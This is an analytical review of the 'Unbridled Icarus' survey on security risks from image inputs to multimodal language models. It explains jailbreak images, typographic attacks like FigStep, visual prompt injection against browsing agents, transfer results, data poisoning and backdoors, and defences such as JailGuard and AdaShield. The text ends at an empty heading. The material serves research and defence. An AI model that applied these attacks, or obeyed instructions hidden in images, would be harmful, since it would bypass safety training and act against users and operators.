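# The "Unbridled Icarus" survey of security risks from image inputs to multimodal language models

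## What the survey covers and how it classifies threats

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input alongside text. A user can photograph a broken pump and ask what is wrong with it, or upload a scanned contract and ask for a summary. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. In 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots that accept images first became widely available, most alignment methods dealt only with text, and security researchers soon found that images could bypass them.

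*Unbridled Icarus* (Fan et al., 2024) is a six-page survey of that early research by Yihe Fan, Yuxin Cao, Ziyu Zhao, Ziyao Liu and Shaofeng Li, who worked at universities and laboratories in China and Singapore. They posted it as a preprint in April 2024, revised it in August, and published it in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, held in Kuching, Malaysia, that October (pages 3428 to 3433, according to the computer science bibliography dblp). The August revision changed little beyond two affiliations and a line thanking the reviewers, so the survey describes the field as it stood around March 2024. They wanted to build a threat model for MLLMs, review the known attacks and defences (they cover 23 attacks and 10 defences), and suggest directions for future research.

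### How an image passes through the model

In the general architecture that Fan and colleagues describe, an image first enters a vision encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The language model cannot use the image embedding directly, so an input projector converts it into the form in which the model represents words. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models that recur throughout the attack literature, use a simple linear layer as the projector, while BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo use more elaborate connectors, according to *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (2024), a survey from the IJCAI conference.

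The language model then takes in the converted image and the typed question and writes an answer. The answer is *y* = *L*(*P*(*E*(*x*)), *t*), where *x* is the image, *t* is the question, and *E*, *P* and *L* are the encoder, projector and language model. Two optional components let a model also produce pictures or sound. An output projector translates signals from the language model into features, and a generator, such as the image model Stable Diffusion, uses those features to produce the output. The answer to the question about the market is text, so it uses neither component.

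Training has two stages. The first, multimodal pre-training, uses pairs of images and text to teach the system how the two relate. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that in LLaVA-type designs, the encoder and the language model stay frozen during this stage, and images reach the language model through a thin projector. The second stage, multimodal instruction tuning, combines supervised training on questions and answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences between outputs.

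Adding vision to an existing text model in this way is called late fusion. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) defines early fusion as multimodal training from the first step. The field has increasingly shifted towards early fusion, according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), though *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still describes most vision-language models as late-fusion designs. Some newer models drop the encoder and feed image patches through a single projection layer. These models did worse on questions about images in the controlled comparisons of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). The 2024 diagram therefore still fits many of the models in use, but it fits early-fusion models less well.

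### Three risks that images bring

Fan and colleagues name three risks. The first is that teaching a model to handle images can weaken the safety training it received on text. A model's refusals depend on the weights of its language model, and instruction tuning can change those weights, often with examples that rarely call for a refusal.

*Unbridled Icarus* states this risk without measuring it, but other work supports the claim. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* cites two experiments. Tu and colleagues found that text attacks succeeded more often on LLaVA than on its underlying language models, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on LLaVA's instruction data made it less safe. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "forgetting effect", which Pantazopoulos and colleagues found when they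 compared three MLLMs with their original language models. It is less clear that images themselves cause the loss of safety, because Qi and colleagues studied fine-tuning in general, and part of the loss may follow from any further training.

A related gap persists in recent models. In one test from *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 45.7% of harmful requests phrased as questions about an image, but only 4.9% of those asking it to locate something in the image. Fine-tuning on safety examples raised the lower figure to 68.9%. The model had some safety behaviour for answering questions about images that did not carry over to locating things in them, which is not quite the same as forgetting.

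Attackers can also optimise an image quickly and covertly. A sentence consists of separate tokens, so an attacker refining a malicious sentence has to swap whole words or fragments and test the result. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and every step from pixel to answer is differentiable. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the probability of a chosen output *y\**, shift all the pixels a little to make that output more likely, and repeat. The attacker seeks a perturbation *δ* that minimises −log *p*(*y\** | *x* + *δ*, *t*) while changing no pixel value by more than a small limit *ε*. Schlarmann and Hein set *ε* at 1/255 or 4/255 in their attacks on OpenFlamingo. This allows each colour value to change by at most one or four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would struggle to see. Qi and colleagues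 estimate that an image attack takes about a twelfth of the computation of a text attack.

Fan and colleagues describe images as more continuous than both text and audio. The comparison with audio is doubtful because sound waves also vary continuously, and two of the attacks in their table work through audio as well as images.

The remaining risk is that malicious content in an image is hard to detect. A filter that checks the typed question about the market will find nothing wrong. To check the photograph, a defender would have to read any lettering, recognise dangerous objects and notice odd patterns in the pixel values, and a tool for one of these jobs helps little with the others. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of 2023, came with a text-recognition tool that screened images for unsafe words, and researchers responded by splitting the words into pieces.

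*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* lists nearly the same risks, but instead of detection it includes the more specific point that models often obey an instruction written inside an image when they would probably refuse the same instruction typed. This is easier to test because a researcher can send one request both ways and compare the answers.

### Entry points, access and goals

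A threat model describes an attacker's access, knowledge and goals. Fan and colleagues recognise two kinds of access. An attacker can either plant harmful examples in the training data or craft the input to a trained model.

"Unbridled Icarus" distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and architecture, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies or, when the target is the training data, must write poisoned examples based on experience. A grey-box attacker has partial access, through either the gradients of the pre-trained encoder or a surrogate model that resembles the target, and relies on attacks developed this way also working on the target.

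There are six goals. The table below restates their definitions and applies each one to the market photograph.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | A false description, either one the attacker chose or any wrong one | The model reports a car park |
| Specific string output | An exact sequence of words, fixed in advance | The model replies with one advertising slogan |
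| Jailbreak | An answer that safety training should prevent | The model gives dangerous instructions |
| Prompt injection | The model treats data as an instruction | Lettering on a stall diverts the model to another task |
| Backdoor implantation | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears | Descriptions are accurate unless a small symbol is in the corner |
| Privacy breach | Confidential facts about users or the model | The model repeats details from earlier in the conversation |

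"Cognitive bias" is an unfortunate label because it is unrelated to the biases psychologists study. The goals also overlap. A backdoor is usually a means to one of the other goals, and "prompt injection" describes how an attack works more than what it achieves.

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an MLLM to read scanned invoices, and a dishonest supplier prints an instruction in pale type at the foot of the page to record the invoice as approved. The point of entry is the multimodal input, the access is black-box because the supplier has never seen the model, and the goal is prompt injection. Suppose the supplier instead guesses which public encoder the product uses and adds faint noise to the scan until its embedding resembles that of a document with an approval stamp. The access is now grey-box and the goal is cognitive bias. The fraud and the victim are the same, but the classification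 changes because the scheme sorts attacks more by technique than by harm.

### What the table of attacks contains

Fan and colleagues apply these labels to 23 attacks and add a label for technique. Structure-based attacks put readable text or recognisable pictures into the image. Perturbation-based attacks use optimisation to alter the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Data poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. Counting the attacks by technique and access gives these totals.

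| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-based | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Perturbation-based | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Data poisoning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

Every white-box and grey-box attack in the survey is perturbation-based. Without gradients, traditional optimisation needs thousands of queries, which cost money and make the attacker easy to spot. The survey classifies only two perturbation-based attacks as black-box. One of these, Wu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4, works through text rather than images, so it fits oddly in a survey of image inputs.

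Of the 23 attacks, eleven have jailbreaking as a listed goal, one has prompt injection and one has a privacy breach. Fifteen target LLaVA, while only five target a commercial system such as GPT-4, Bard or Gemini. The field was very young, with eleven of the papers having preprint dates of February or March 2024, weeks before the survey appeared.

Researchers in early 2024, then, worked mostly on models whose open weights gave them gradients, and usually pursued a goal they knew from text-only models. These numbers measure research effort and are a poor guide to danger. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, but prompt injection and privacy breaches can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. By this count, those two threats had received the least attention.

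The count calls for some caution because Fan and colleagues don't say how they searched for papers. Their table omits five of the fourteen attacks listed in the table in *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text*, including one that makes a model misuse its tools and one that extracts private information about people in images. The count also depends on how attacks are labelled. That survey's table records leaks of context or system prompts for two attacks that both surveys list, so another reader might well have counted more than one privacy breach. But the imbalance is too large for a few changed labels to remove.

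### How other surveys divide the field

The IJCAI survey divides its subject into evaluation, attack and defence, and its attacks into malicious images and malicious text. Its most useful addition is a column for who the attacker is. In ten of its fourteen attacks the attacker is the user, in three it is a third party, and in one it can be either. The column separates the invoice fraud from a user's own jailbreak, a distinction that "Unbridled Icarus" does not make. The IJCAI survey also has a separate section on evaluation, which lists eight safety datasets side by side and shows how differently researchers measure success. However, it leaves out AI agents, which "Unbridled Icarus" includes. It also uses "visual prompt injection" for any harmful text placed in an image, so it counts some attacks as prompt injections that "Unbridled Icarus" counts as jailbreaks.

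*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead uses four levels that follow the data through the system, namely input, encoder, generator and output. An attacker can reach each level, and a defender can act there. The supplier's pale type belongs to the input level, where a filter might catch it, and the faint noise belongs to the encoder level, where a sturdier encoder might help. This is probably the most practical of the four arrangements for someone who has to protect a product. The survey also covers audio, video and models that generate images, but it is about jailbreaking, so it largely leaves out goals such as privacy breaches.

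Chen and colleagues, writing in January 2026, cover text-only and vision-language models together under attack, defence and evaluation. This makes it easier to see what the two have in common. For instance, a defence that varies a query and checks whether the answers agree can work on both text and images. Chen and colleagues separate jailbreaks from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce without any attacker, but elsewhere they blur the distinction by calling jailbreaking a "structural hallucination". They sort visual attacks into prompt-based image injection, combined changes to prompt and image, and transfer from a proxy model. Prompt-based injection is a loose class that includes both FigStep, which prints a harmful request as an image, and ImgTrojan, which poisons the training data. These two attacks need quite different defences, and Fan and colleagues classify them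 separately.

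## How the attacks work

### Readable text in an image

The FigStep attack works through an ordinary chat window. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) turned forbidden requests into images of unfinished lists and uploaded each with a harmless typed message asking the model to complete the list. The language model had learned to refuse from typed text. When developers add vision, they train the system to convert images into a form the language model can understand. This lets the model read a sentence in an image, but nothing in the training makes the converted image resemble the typed sentence closely enough to trigger a refusal. Gong and colleagues conclude that these converted images, called embeddings, match text in meaning but not in safety. They also think the unfinished format helps, because a model that has started to fill in a list tends to continue.

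The test used 500 harmful questions on ten topics, written by GPT-4 and checked by hand. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models from 2023. Five of the six use a version of the same language model, Vicuna, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

The attack still works on newer open models, though the gain is smaller. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep's images on five of them, leaving out three topics where the harm was debatable. The average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 40.6% without the attack. On LLaVA-1.6, the images lowered the rate from 80.3% to 47.9%, because that model answered most of the harmful questions when simply asked. A high success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests.

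Gong and colleagues later built a variant for GPT-4V and GPT-4o in which the printed words are split into pieces. Fan and colleagues describe this variant as if it were the whole method, comparing it to assembling a puzzle.

Someone other than the user can also exploit a model's ability to read images. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated prompt injection through an image on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Fan and colleagues cite this as a basic structure-based strategy. Gong and colleagues distinguish it from FigStep. In a prompt injection, the text in the image competes with what the user typed, whereas in FigStep the two work together because the user wants the model to obey the image.

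The competition matters more when the model can act. Suppose an assistant operates a web browser by reading screenshots. The user's request and the text on the page both reach the same language model, so anyone who can write on the page can try to redirect the assistant. The attacker needs no gradients, optimisation or contact with the user. This is probably the most practical attack in the survey, yet Rehberger's demonstration is missing from its table of 23. The table's only prompt injection is a white-box attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who used optimisation to hide instructions in images and sounds.

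### Pixels changed by optimisation

The best-known jailbreak image comes from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They chose the image that solves

*x*′ = arg min Σᵢ −log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*), for *x* in *B*.

Here *x* is a candidate image and each *yᵢ* is one of a small set of target sentences. The term *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the model generates that sentence after receiving the image, and *B* is the set of images the attacker will accept. Because −log *p* falls as *p* rises, the image with the smallest sum, *x*′, makes the target sentences as probable as possible. Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. In the restricted version of the attack, *B* held only images whose pixels each differed from a picture of a panda by no more than a set limit, such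 as 16/255.

This formula does not include the harmful request. The attacker adds it afterwards, and the same image works with many different requests. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, a technique that adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input instead of its weights. On this view, the 66 sentences are examples of a task, and the model generalises from them to other kinds of harmful output.

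They tested this on MiniGPT-4 with 1,225 text prompts designed to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic classifier marked 34.8% of outputs as toxic in at least one way with an ordinary image, and 53.6% with the altered one. The share rose to 67.2% when each pixel value could change by up to 64/255 of its range. They also wrote 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

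| Type of request | Ordinary image | Altered image (16/255) | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2 | 61.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 68.9 |
| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 26.7 |

None of the 66 sentences concerned ordinary crime, yet compliance with requests about it rose from 50.1% to 80.0%, which is good evidence that the attack generalises. But MiniGPT-4 complied with half of those requests even when given a harmless image of a panda, so its safeguard was already weak.

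The last column shows results for the text attack, which has the same objective but takes far more computation. It produced toxic output on 54.8% of the 1,225 prompts, about the same as the restricted image, even though the text was allowed to look like gibberish. Qi and colleagues note that better methods for searching over text could narrow the gap between text and image attacks.

A jailbreak image can also spread between AI agents. Fan and colleagues report that *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) introduced one optimised image to a single agent in a group, and the likelihood of infection rose exponentially with each round of chat. The attack was white-box and targeted LLaVA, so it does not show how far an image would spread among agents that run on different models.

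Other attacks try to make the model produce an exact sentence. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) tested whether a stranger could harm an honest user, for instance by posting a picture that the model will caption with a message telling people to reset their password. The changes to the picture therefore had to be too small to notice. With changes of up to 4/255, the password message appeared in OpenFlamingo's caption every time. At 1/255 it appeared for 51.7% of images, and a longer false claim about vaccine side effects appeared for only 4%. Lowering the caption's quality was much easier than inserting a chosen sentence. Even at 1/255, a standard score for caption quality fell from 84.0 to 9.6, where randomly shuffled captions score about 3.

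Qi and colleagues posted their paper in June 2023. Schlarmann and Hein posted theirs in August and cited the earlier one as concurrent work. Fan and colleagues reverse this order and call Schlarmann and Hein's paper the first demonstration that adversarial images work on MLLMs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, May 2023), which the survey also lists, is older than both.

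### Attacking a model through its encoder

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the target model's internals. They started from a sentence they wanted the model to produce, such as a description of a sports car, and used an image generator to draw it. They then altered an unrelated photograph so that a public encoder, such as CLIP, gave it nearly the same embedding as the drawing. They did this by maximising *f*(*x*′) · *f*(*g*), where *f* is the encoder, *x*′ the altered photograph and *g* the drawing, while keeping *x*′ close to the original. This took less than a second per image. Given the altered photographs, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and BLIP-2 described something like the drawings. When the attacker could also query the target, Zhao and colleagues improved the image by adding random noise and estimating a gradient from how the answers changed.

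In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) turned the same idea into a jailbreak. They altered an innocent-looking image until its CLIP embedding nearly matched that of a dangerous picture or printed word, then paired it with a typed question that doesn't name its subject. The model takes the subject from the image, so the harmful request forms only inside the model. The attacker needs the encoder's gradients but no access to the language model.

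Fan and colleagues list this attack as black-box and structure-based, and say it puts harmful triggers directly into the images. By their own definitions, it is grey-box and perturbation-based, because it uses the encoder's gradients to optimise pixels. The mistake is understandable, because Shayegani and colleagues describe their access to the language model as black-box. With this corrected, the table has seven grey-box and seven black-box attacks, and only two structure-based attacks, both of which rely on readable text.

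### Whether the images transfer

Fan and colleagues treat it as established that attacks transfer between models, and say that only the explanation is missing. For jailbreaks, they rely partly on *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, in which Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) optimised one image against three versions of MiniGPT-4 and tried it on other models. Niu, Ren and colleagues reported success rates of 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA.

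A much larger experiment a few months later found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it targeted, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took about as many steps as one optimised against a single model, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

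Schaeffer and colleagues then tested cases where transfer should be easier. When two models started out identical and one received extra training data, an image made for the first partly worked on the second. The share of answers that were both harmful and useful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. Transfer also weakened as a single model went through more training. It was strong only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together. Even this attack failed on a model whose developers had trained the connector between encoder and language model in a separate stage. This suggests that the connector matters a great deal, and an outside attacker has little chance of copying it.

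They conjecture that this happens because images give the optimiser too much freedom. A well-known text attack chooses among at most 10 to the power of 100 strings, while a modest image has around 10 to the power of two million possible versions. With so many versions, at least one will nearly always work by exploiting only the peculiarities of the models under attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why Niu and colleagues got a different answer, but they found several differences in method. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, which would include nonsense, and they did not report how often the models complied without the attack. Their figure for LLaVA is close to the rate that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in their own models with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave LLaVA the prompt from one of the published examples of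 transfer, without an image, and got almost the same harmful answer. The 59% results are harder to dismiss, but they are weak evidence without a baseline.

Qi and colleagues had measured a baseline, and their attack images did transfer to other models, though unevenly. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised toxic output on InstructBLIP, which shares its language model, from 34.2% to 57.5%. On a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, toxic output rose from 9.2% to 17.9%. Both increases are for the most effective of several images, and producing more toxic text is a less demanding test than giving a useful answer to a harmful request.

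UltraBreak, an attack Cui and colleagues published in February 2026, limits the image to patterns that survive small transformations and rewards any output close in meaning to the target. It succeeded on 57.6% of harmful requests from a standard set, tested on four open models that were not used to make the image. The accompanying text accounts for some of that success, since it reached 25.5% with no image. An image made without the limits reached only 29.9%, which fits the conjecture about too much freedom.

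The evidence on commercial models is weaker. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small or old, and left out the most harmful requests. Success averaged 32.3%, against 20.0% with no attack. They call this "highly effective", which seems overstated for a gain of 12 points. They give no result for the typed text alone on these models, so the image may account for only part of the gain. In their tests on open models, the attacks generally transferred less well to larger models, so larger commercial models may well be harder to jailbreak this way.

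### Misdescription and jailbreaking

Images that make a model misdescribe a scene transfer far better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called O-Attack on ten frontier commercial models in September 2026. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. Its success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. O-Attack builds on Zhao and colleagues' approach, but it matches embeddings across several late layers of three public CLIP encoders, while earlier attacks used only the final layer. Asking the model to reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70% with high reasoning effort.

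An attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered image resembled its description of the attacker's chosen scene. The attack didn't have to overcome a refusal, because the model was describing an image as usual, but from an embedding that represented the wrong scene. Different encoders learn to represent scenes in similar ways, and Nie and colleagues measured this similarity between CLIP and the encoders of two target models. Because of this similarity, a change that moves an image from "street" to "kitchen" in one encoder has a fair chance of doing so in another.

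A jailbreak must also change whether the language model refuses. That depends on the connector, the language model and the safety training, which vary much more from one product to the next. This would explain why two large bodies of evidence seem to disagree. O-Attack's 77.1% doesn't show that images can jailbreak frontier models, and those models may still misread altered images despite Schaeffer and colleagues' failures.

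By the survey's own labels, most of its evidence for transfer concerns misdescription, the easier goal. Of the six attacks it lists as grey-box, four aim only to make the model misdescribe an image, one aims at both misdescription and jailbreaking, and one, by Niu and colleagues, aims only at jailbreaking.

Misdescription can be a safety problem even without a jailbreak, because a platform that uses the model for moderation could let harmful images through. Nie and colleagues asked models to flag violent, sexual, shocking or illegal images. After the attack, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

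### Poisoned training data

A poisoning attack alters the pairs of images and text used to train a model. Training raises the probability of each text given its image, so if enough pairs attach a false description to one kind of image, the model learns that description. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to the poisoned images only. The model still learns normal behaviour from the clean examples, so a developer who tests it on ordinary images sees nothing wrong.

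The survey covers three poisoning attacks. Shadowcast, by Xu and colleagues, makes the poisoned model misidentify images and give false information. VL-Trojan, by Liang and colleagues, plants a trigger in either the image or the typed instruction, which lets the attacker control OpenFlamingo's output. Fan and colleagues describe it as the first backdoor in an MLLM. ImgTrojan, by Tao and colleagues, replaces captions with jailbreak prompts so that an image can later help elicit harmful answers.

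Fan and colleagues contradict themselves about which training stage Shadowcast poisons. They give multimodal pre-training in the text but instruction tuning in the table. The table's key has no code for pre-training, which may explain the mismatch. The difference matters to a defender because the two stages use different data, often from different suppliers.

"Unbridled Icarus" also counts the cost of retraining as a drawback of poisoning, but the attacker doesn't have to pay it. An attacker can add bad examples to a public dataset and wait for a developer to download it and train a model they were going to train anyway. The harder part is getting enough poisoned examples into the dataset and keeping them from being filtered out.

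Lu and colleagues' AnyDoor creates a backdoor without poisoning the training data, so checking that data would not reveal it. The survey classes it as a perturbation-based attack. AnyDoor adds an optimised pattern to the images that a trained model receives, and the harmful behaviour appears only when the typed question contains a chosen phrase.

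## The defences and how well they hold

Fan and colleagues sort ten defences by when they act. Five change how developers train a model, and five work once the model is in use. The survey gives no success rates for any of them. It also mixes defences for chat models with defences for CLIP alone, a difference that matters to anyone choosing a defence. Three of the five training-time methods are for CLIP alone.

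### Teaching a chat model to refuse

In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built RTVLM, a dataset of 5,200 images and questions meant to make a model fail. Some questions rest on a false premise, others ask for private details about a person in a photograph, and 400 examples put a text jailbreak into an image. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 1,600 examples, using answers written by GPT-4V, which took about half an hour on one graphics processor. On 100 separate test examples, the model's average score rose from 6.27 to 6.88 out of 10, and it did no worse on a general benchmark.

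The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the model learning to write like GPT-4V, which also awarded the scores. Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4V about the original models, but the published human ratings don't cover the fine-tuned one. The average also combines jailbreaks with questions about fairness and false premises, so it can't show how many jailbreaks the training stopped. The test contained no optimised images.

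On jailbreak images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.14, while LLaVA-RLHF, which had extra training on human preferences, scored only 3.54. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary alignment data doesn't include these cases. If so, developers can't rely on general preference training to cover images.

DRESS, another chat model, learns from written feedback. GPT-4 comments on its answers, and training uses those comments to make later answers more helpful, honest and harmless. Unlike a score, a comment can explain what was wrong with an answer, but having GPT-4 write it costs money. Fan and colleagues credit DRESS with better answers and better conversations over several turns, but they don't mention any attack that it withstood. It is probably best seen as general alignment training that might also help against some attacks.

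### Defences built for CLIP

An attacker can poison CLIP by putting false captions on just 0.0001% of its training pairs, which can make the model misclassify a chosen image, according to earlier work cited in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023).

Their defence, RoCLIP, relies on the fact that CLIP learns a link faster when many similar examples support it. CLIP quickly learns to match pictures of deer with captions about deer because the data contains many such pairs. A picture of a deer with a caption about a truck lacks that support, so CLIP learns the false link more slowly. On every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the closest match to the image from a changing pool of captions. A normal picture of a deer usually gets another caption about deer, while the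 poisoned picture usually gets one unrelated to trucks. RoCLIP also crops, blurs and recolours images and changes some words in the captions.

Yang and colleagues trained CLIP on a million image-caption pairs and attacked 16 chosen images. The attack succeeded on 93.75% of them without the defence and on 12.5% with it. The defence also cut a backdoor's success rate from 78% to zero. In a smaller experiment, it added about 6% to the running time. When the model classified images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without further training, the defence lowered its accuracy from 9.6% to 6.6%. Yang and colleagues describe the effect on this kind of classification as slight. Much of the protection may come from the simple changes to images and captions, which alone cut backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.33% and poisoning success from 75% to 12.5% in the smaller experiment.

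RoCLIP isn't suited to the three poisoning attacks in the survey's table. The table places all three in instruction tuning, where a developer can't swap the answer to one question for the answer to another. RoCLIP also can't help a developer who downloads an already trained encoder, because it works only during CLIP's training.

The other two CLIP defences adjust text. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". An attacker alters the picture until the wrong sentence is the closest. AdvPT, the method that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that training can adjust. In the notation of *NAP-Tuning* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, training looks for the vectors *V* that maximise

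*s*(*x*ₐ, [*V*, *y*]).

Here *x*ₐ is an altered image, *y* is the name of its true class, and *s* measures the similarity between the image and text embeddings. Training therefore moves the embedding of the correct sentence towards where attacks tend to push the embedding of the image.

AdvPT was at least ten times faster than adversarial training, which retrains the model itself on altered images. It beat hand-written prompts across eight image datasets, though Zhang and colleagues found that greater robustness reduced generalisation somewhat. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) showed that a single learned word can help. With alterations of up to 4/255, they report average gains of 13% in accuracy and 8.5% in robustness over hand-written prompts. Fan and colleagues call both methods AdvPT, but the one-word method is called APT.

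AdvPT and APT improve the sentences that pass through CLIP's text encoder. LLaVA takes only its image encoder from CLIP, so an altered photograph still produces the same misleading embedding for its language model. Both methods suit a product that uses CLIP to sort pictures into categories, but they don't protect a chat model.

Training can protect a chat model from altered images only by changing the encoder or the layers after it. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) changed both. They trained a CLIP model from scratch against adversarial images, then used adversarial images again when instruction-tuning a LLaVA model. This improved robustness over earlier robust models by about 30% in captioning and 20% in answering questions about images. The approach therefore addresses misdescription attacks, which target these tasks and transfer best between models.

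This adversarial training is expensive because it repeats pre-training on web-scale data. Qi and colleagues had argued in 2023 that adversarial training costs too much at the scale of large language models, and that it assumes small alterations, while a user who wants a jailbreak doesn't care how strange the image looks. Wang and colleagues show that a well-funded developer can overcome at least part of the cost problem, but the defence still assumes small alterations.

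### Checks added during use

Fan and colleagues present the inference-time defences as a way to avoid the computation that training requires, but most of these defences add computation to each query.

JailGuard tries to detect attacks by making several altered copies of a query, sending each to the model and comparing the answers. An attack often depends on details that the alterations disturb, so some copies may produce a harmful answer and others a refusal. An ordinary question should get much the same answer each time. Running five copies takes roughly five times the computation.

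JailGuard should work best against optimised images, whose effect depends on exact pixel values. Large printed text is harder to disturb, and if an attack works on every altered copy, the answers agree and JailGuard misses it. When Gong and colleagues added heavy random noise to FigStep's images, the attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and it stayed at 92% on LLaVA. This was not a direct test of JailGuard, which could use other alterations, but it shows that not all attacks are fragile.

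MLLM-Protector inspects the model's answer, regardless of how the attack works. One component estimates whether the answer is harmful, and another rewrites it if necessary. In principle this can stop a jailbreak that nobody has seen before, but it requires running an extra model on every answer. The detector is its weak point. Qi and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on the output from one of their attack images, and one marked 53.6% of it as toxic while the other marked 46.4%. They also warn that false alarms can introduce bias and make a model less helpful.

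When a model receives a harmful request, InferAligner shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with safe behaviour, to make a safe answer more likely. It gets this direction from "steering vectors" taken from a model with good safety training. The operator needs access to the target model's internals, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use the method. InferAligner also has to detect that a request is harmful, which may be difficult with images. Gong and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests looked clearly different inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 when typed, but overlapped when sent as images.

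AdaShield defends against structure-based jailbreaks, the class that includes FigStep, by adding a protective instruction to each prompt, so the model needs no retraining. It combines a hand-written instruction with an automatic process that builds a pool of alternatives for different situations. Fan and colleagues report it as a success. Gong and colleagues had less success with a simpler version, which told the model to check the image for harmful instructions and refuse to follow them. FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

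These findings conflict less than they seem. Gong and colleagues used one fixed instruction, while AdaShield adapts the wording. Gong and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked, which hides much of a defence's effect. Suppose a defence halves each attempt's chance of success from 60% to 30%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, without the defence and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, with it. A service that suspends users after a few suspicious requests would therefore gain more from a protective prompt than FigStep's figures suggest, but it would gain very little against an attacker with unlimited attempts.

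ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", replaces an unsafe image with a written description so that the model answers from text alone, which is the form of request that safety training covers best. Another experiment by Gong and colleagues supports this approach. When they typed all of FigStep's content instead of printing part of it in an image, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 60% on LLaVA, from 90% to 30% on MiniGPT-4, and from 82% to zero on CogVLM. CogVLM often fails to understand questions without an image, so not all of its fall reflects better safety.

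The 60% on LLaVA points to a limit of ECSO, which can only be as safe as the model's behaviour on text. Writing the description also takes extra computation, and the description may leave out details the user wanted. If an attack has made the model misread the image, the description will probably repeat the mistake.

### Cleaning the image

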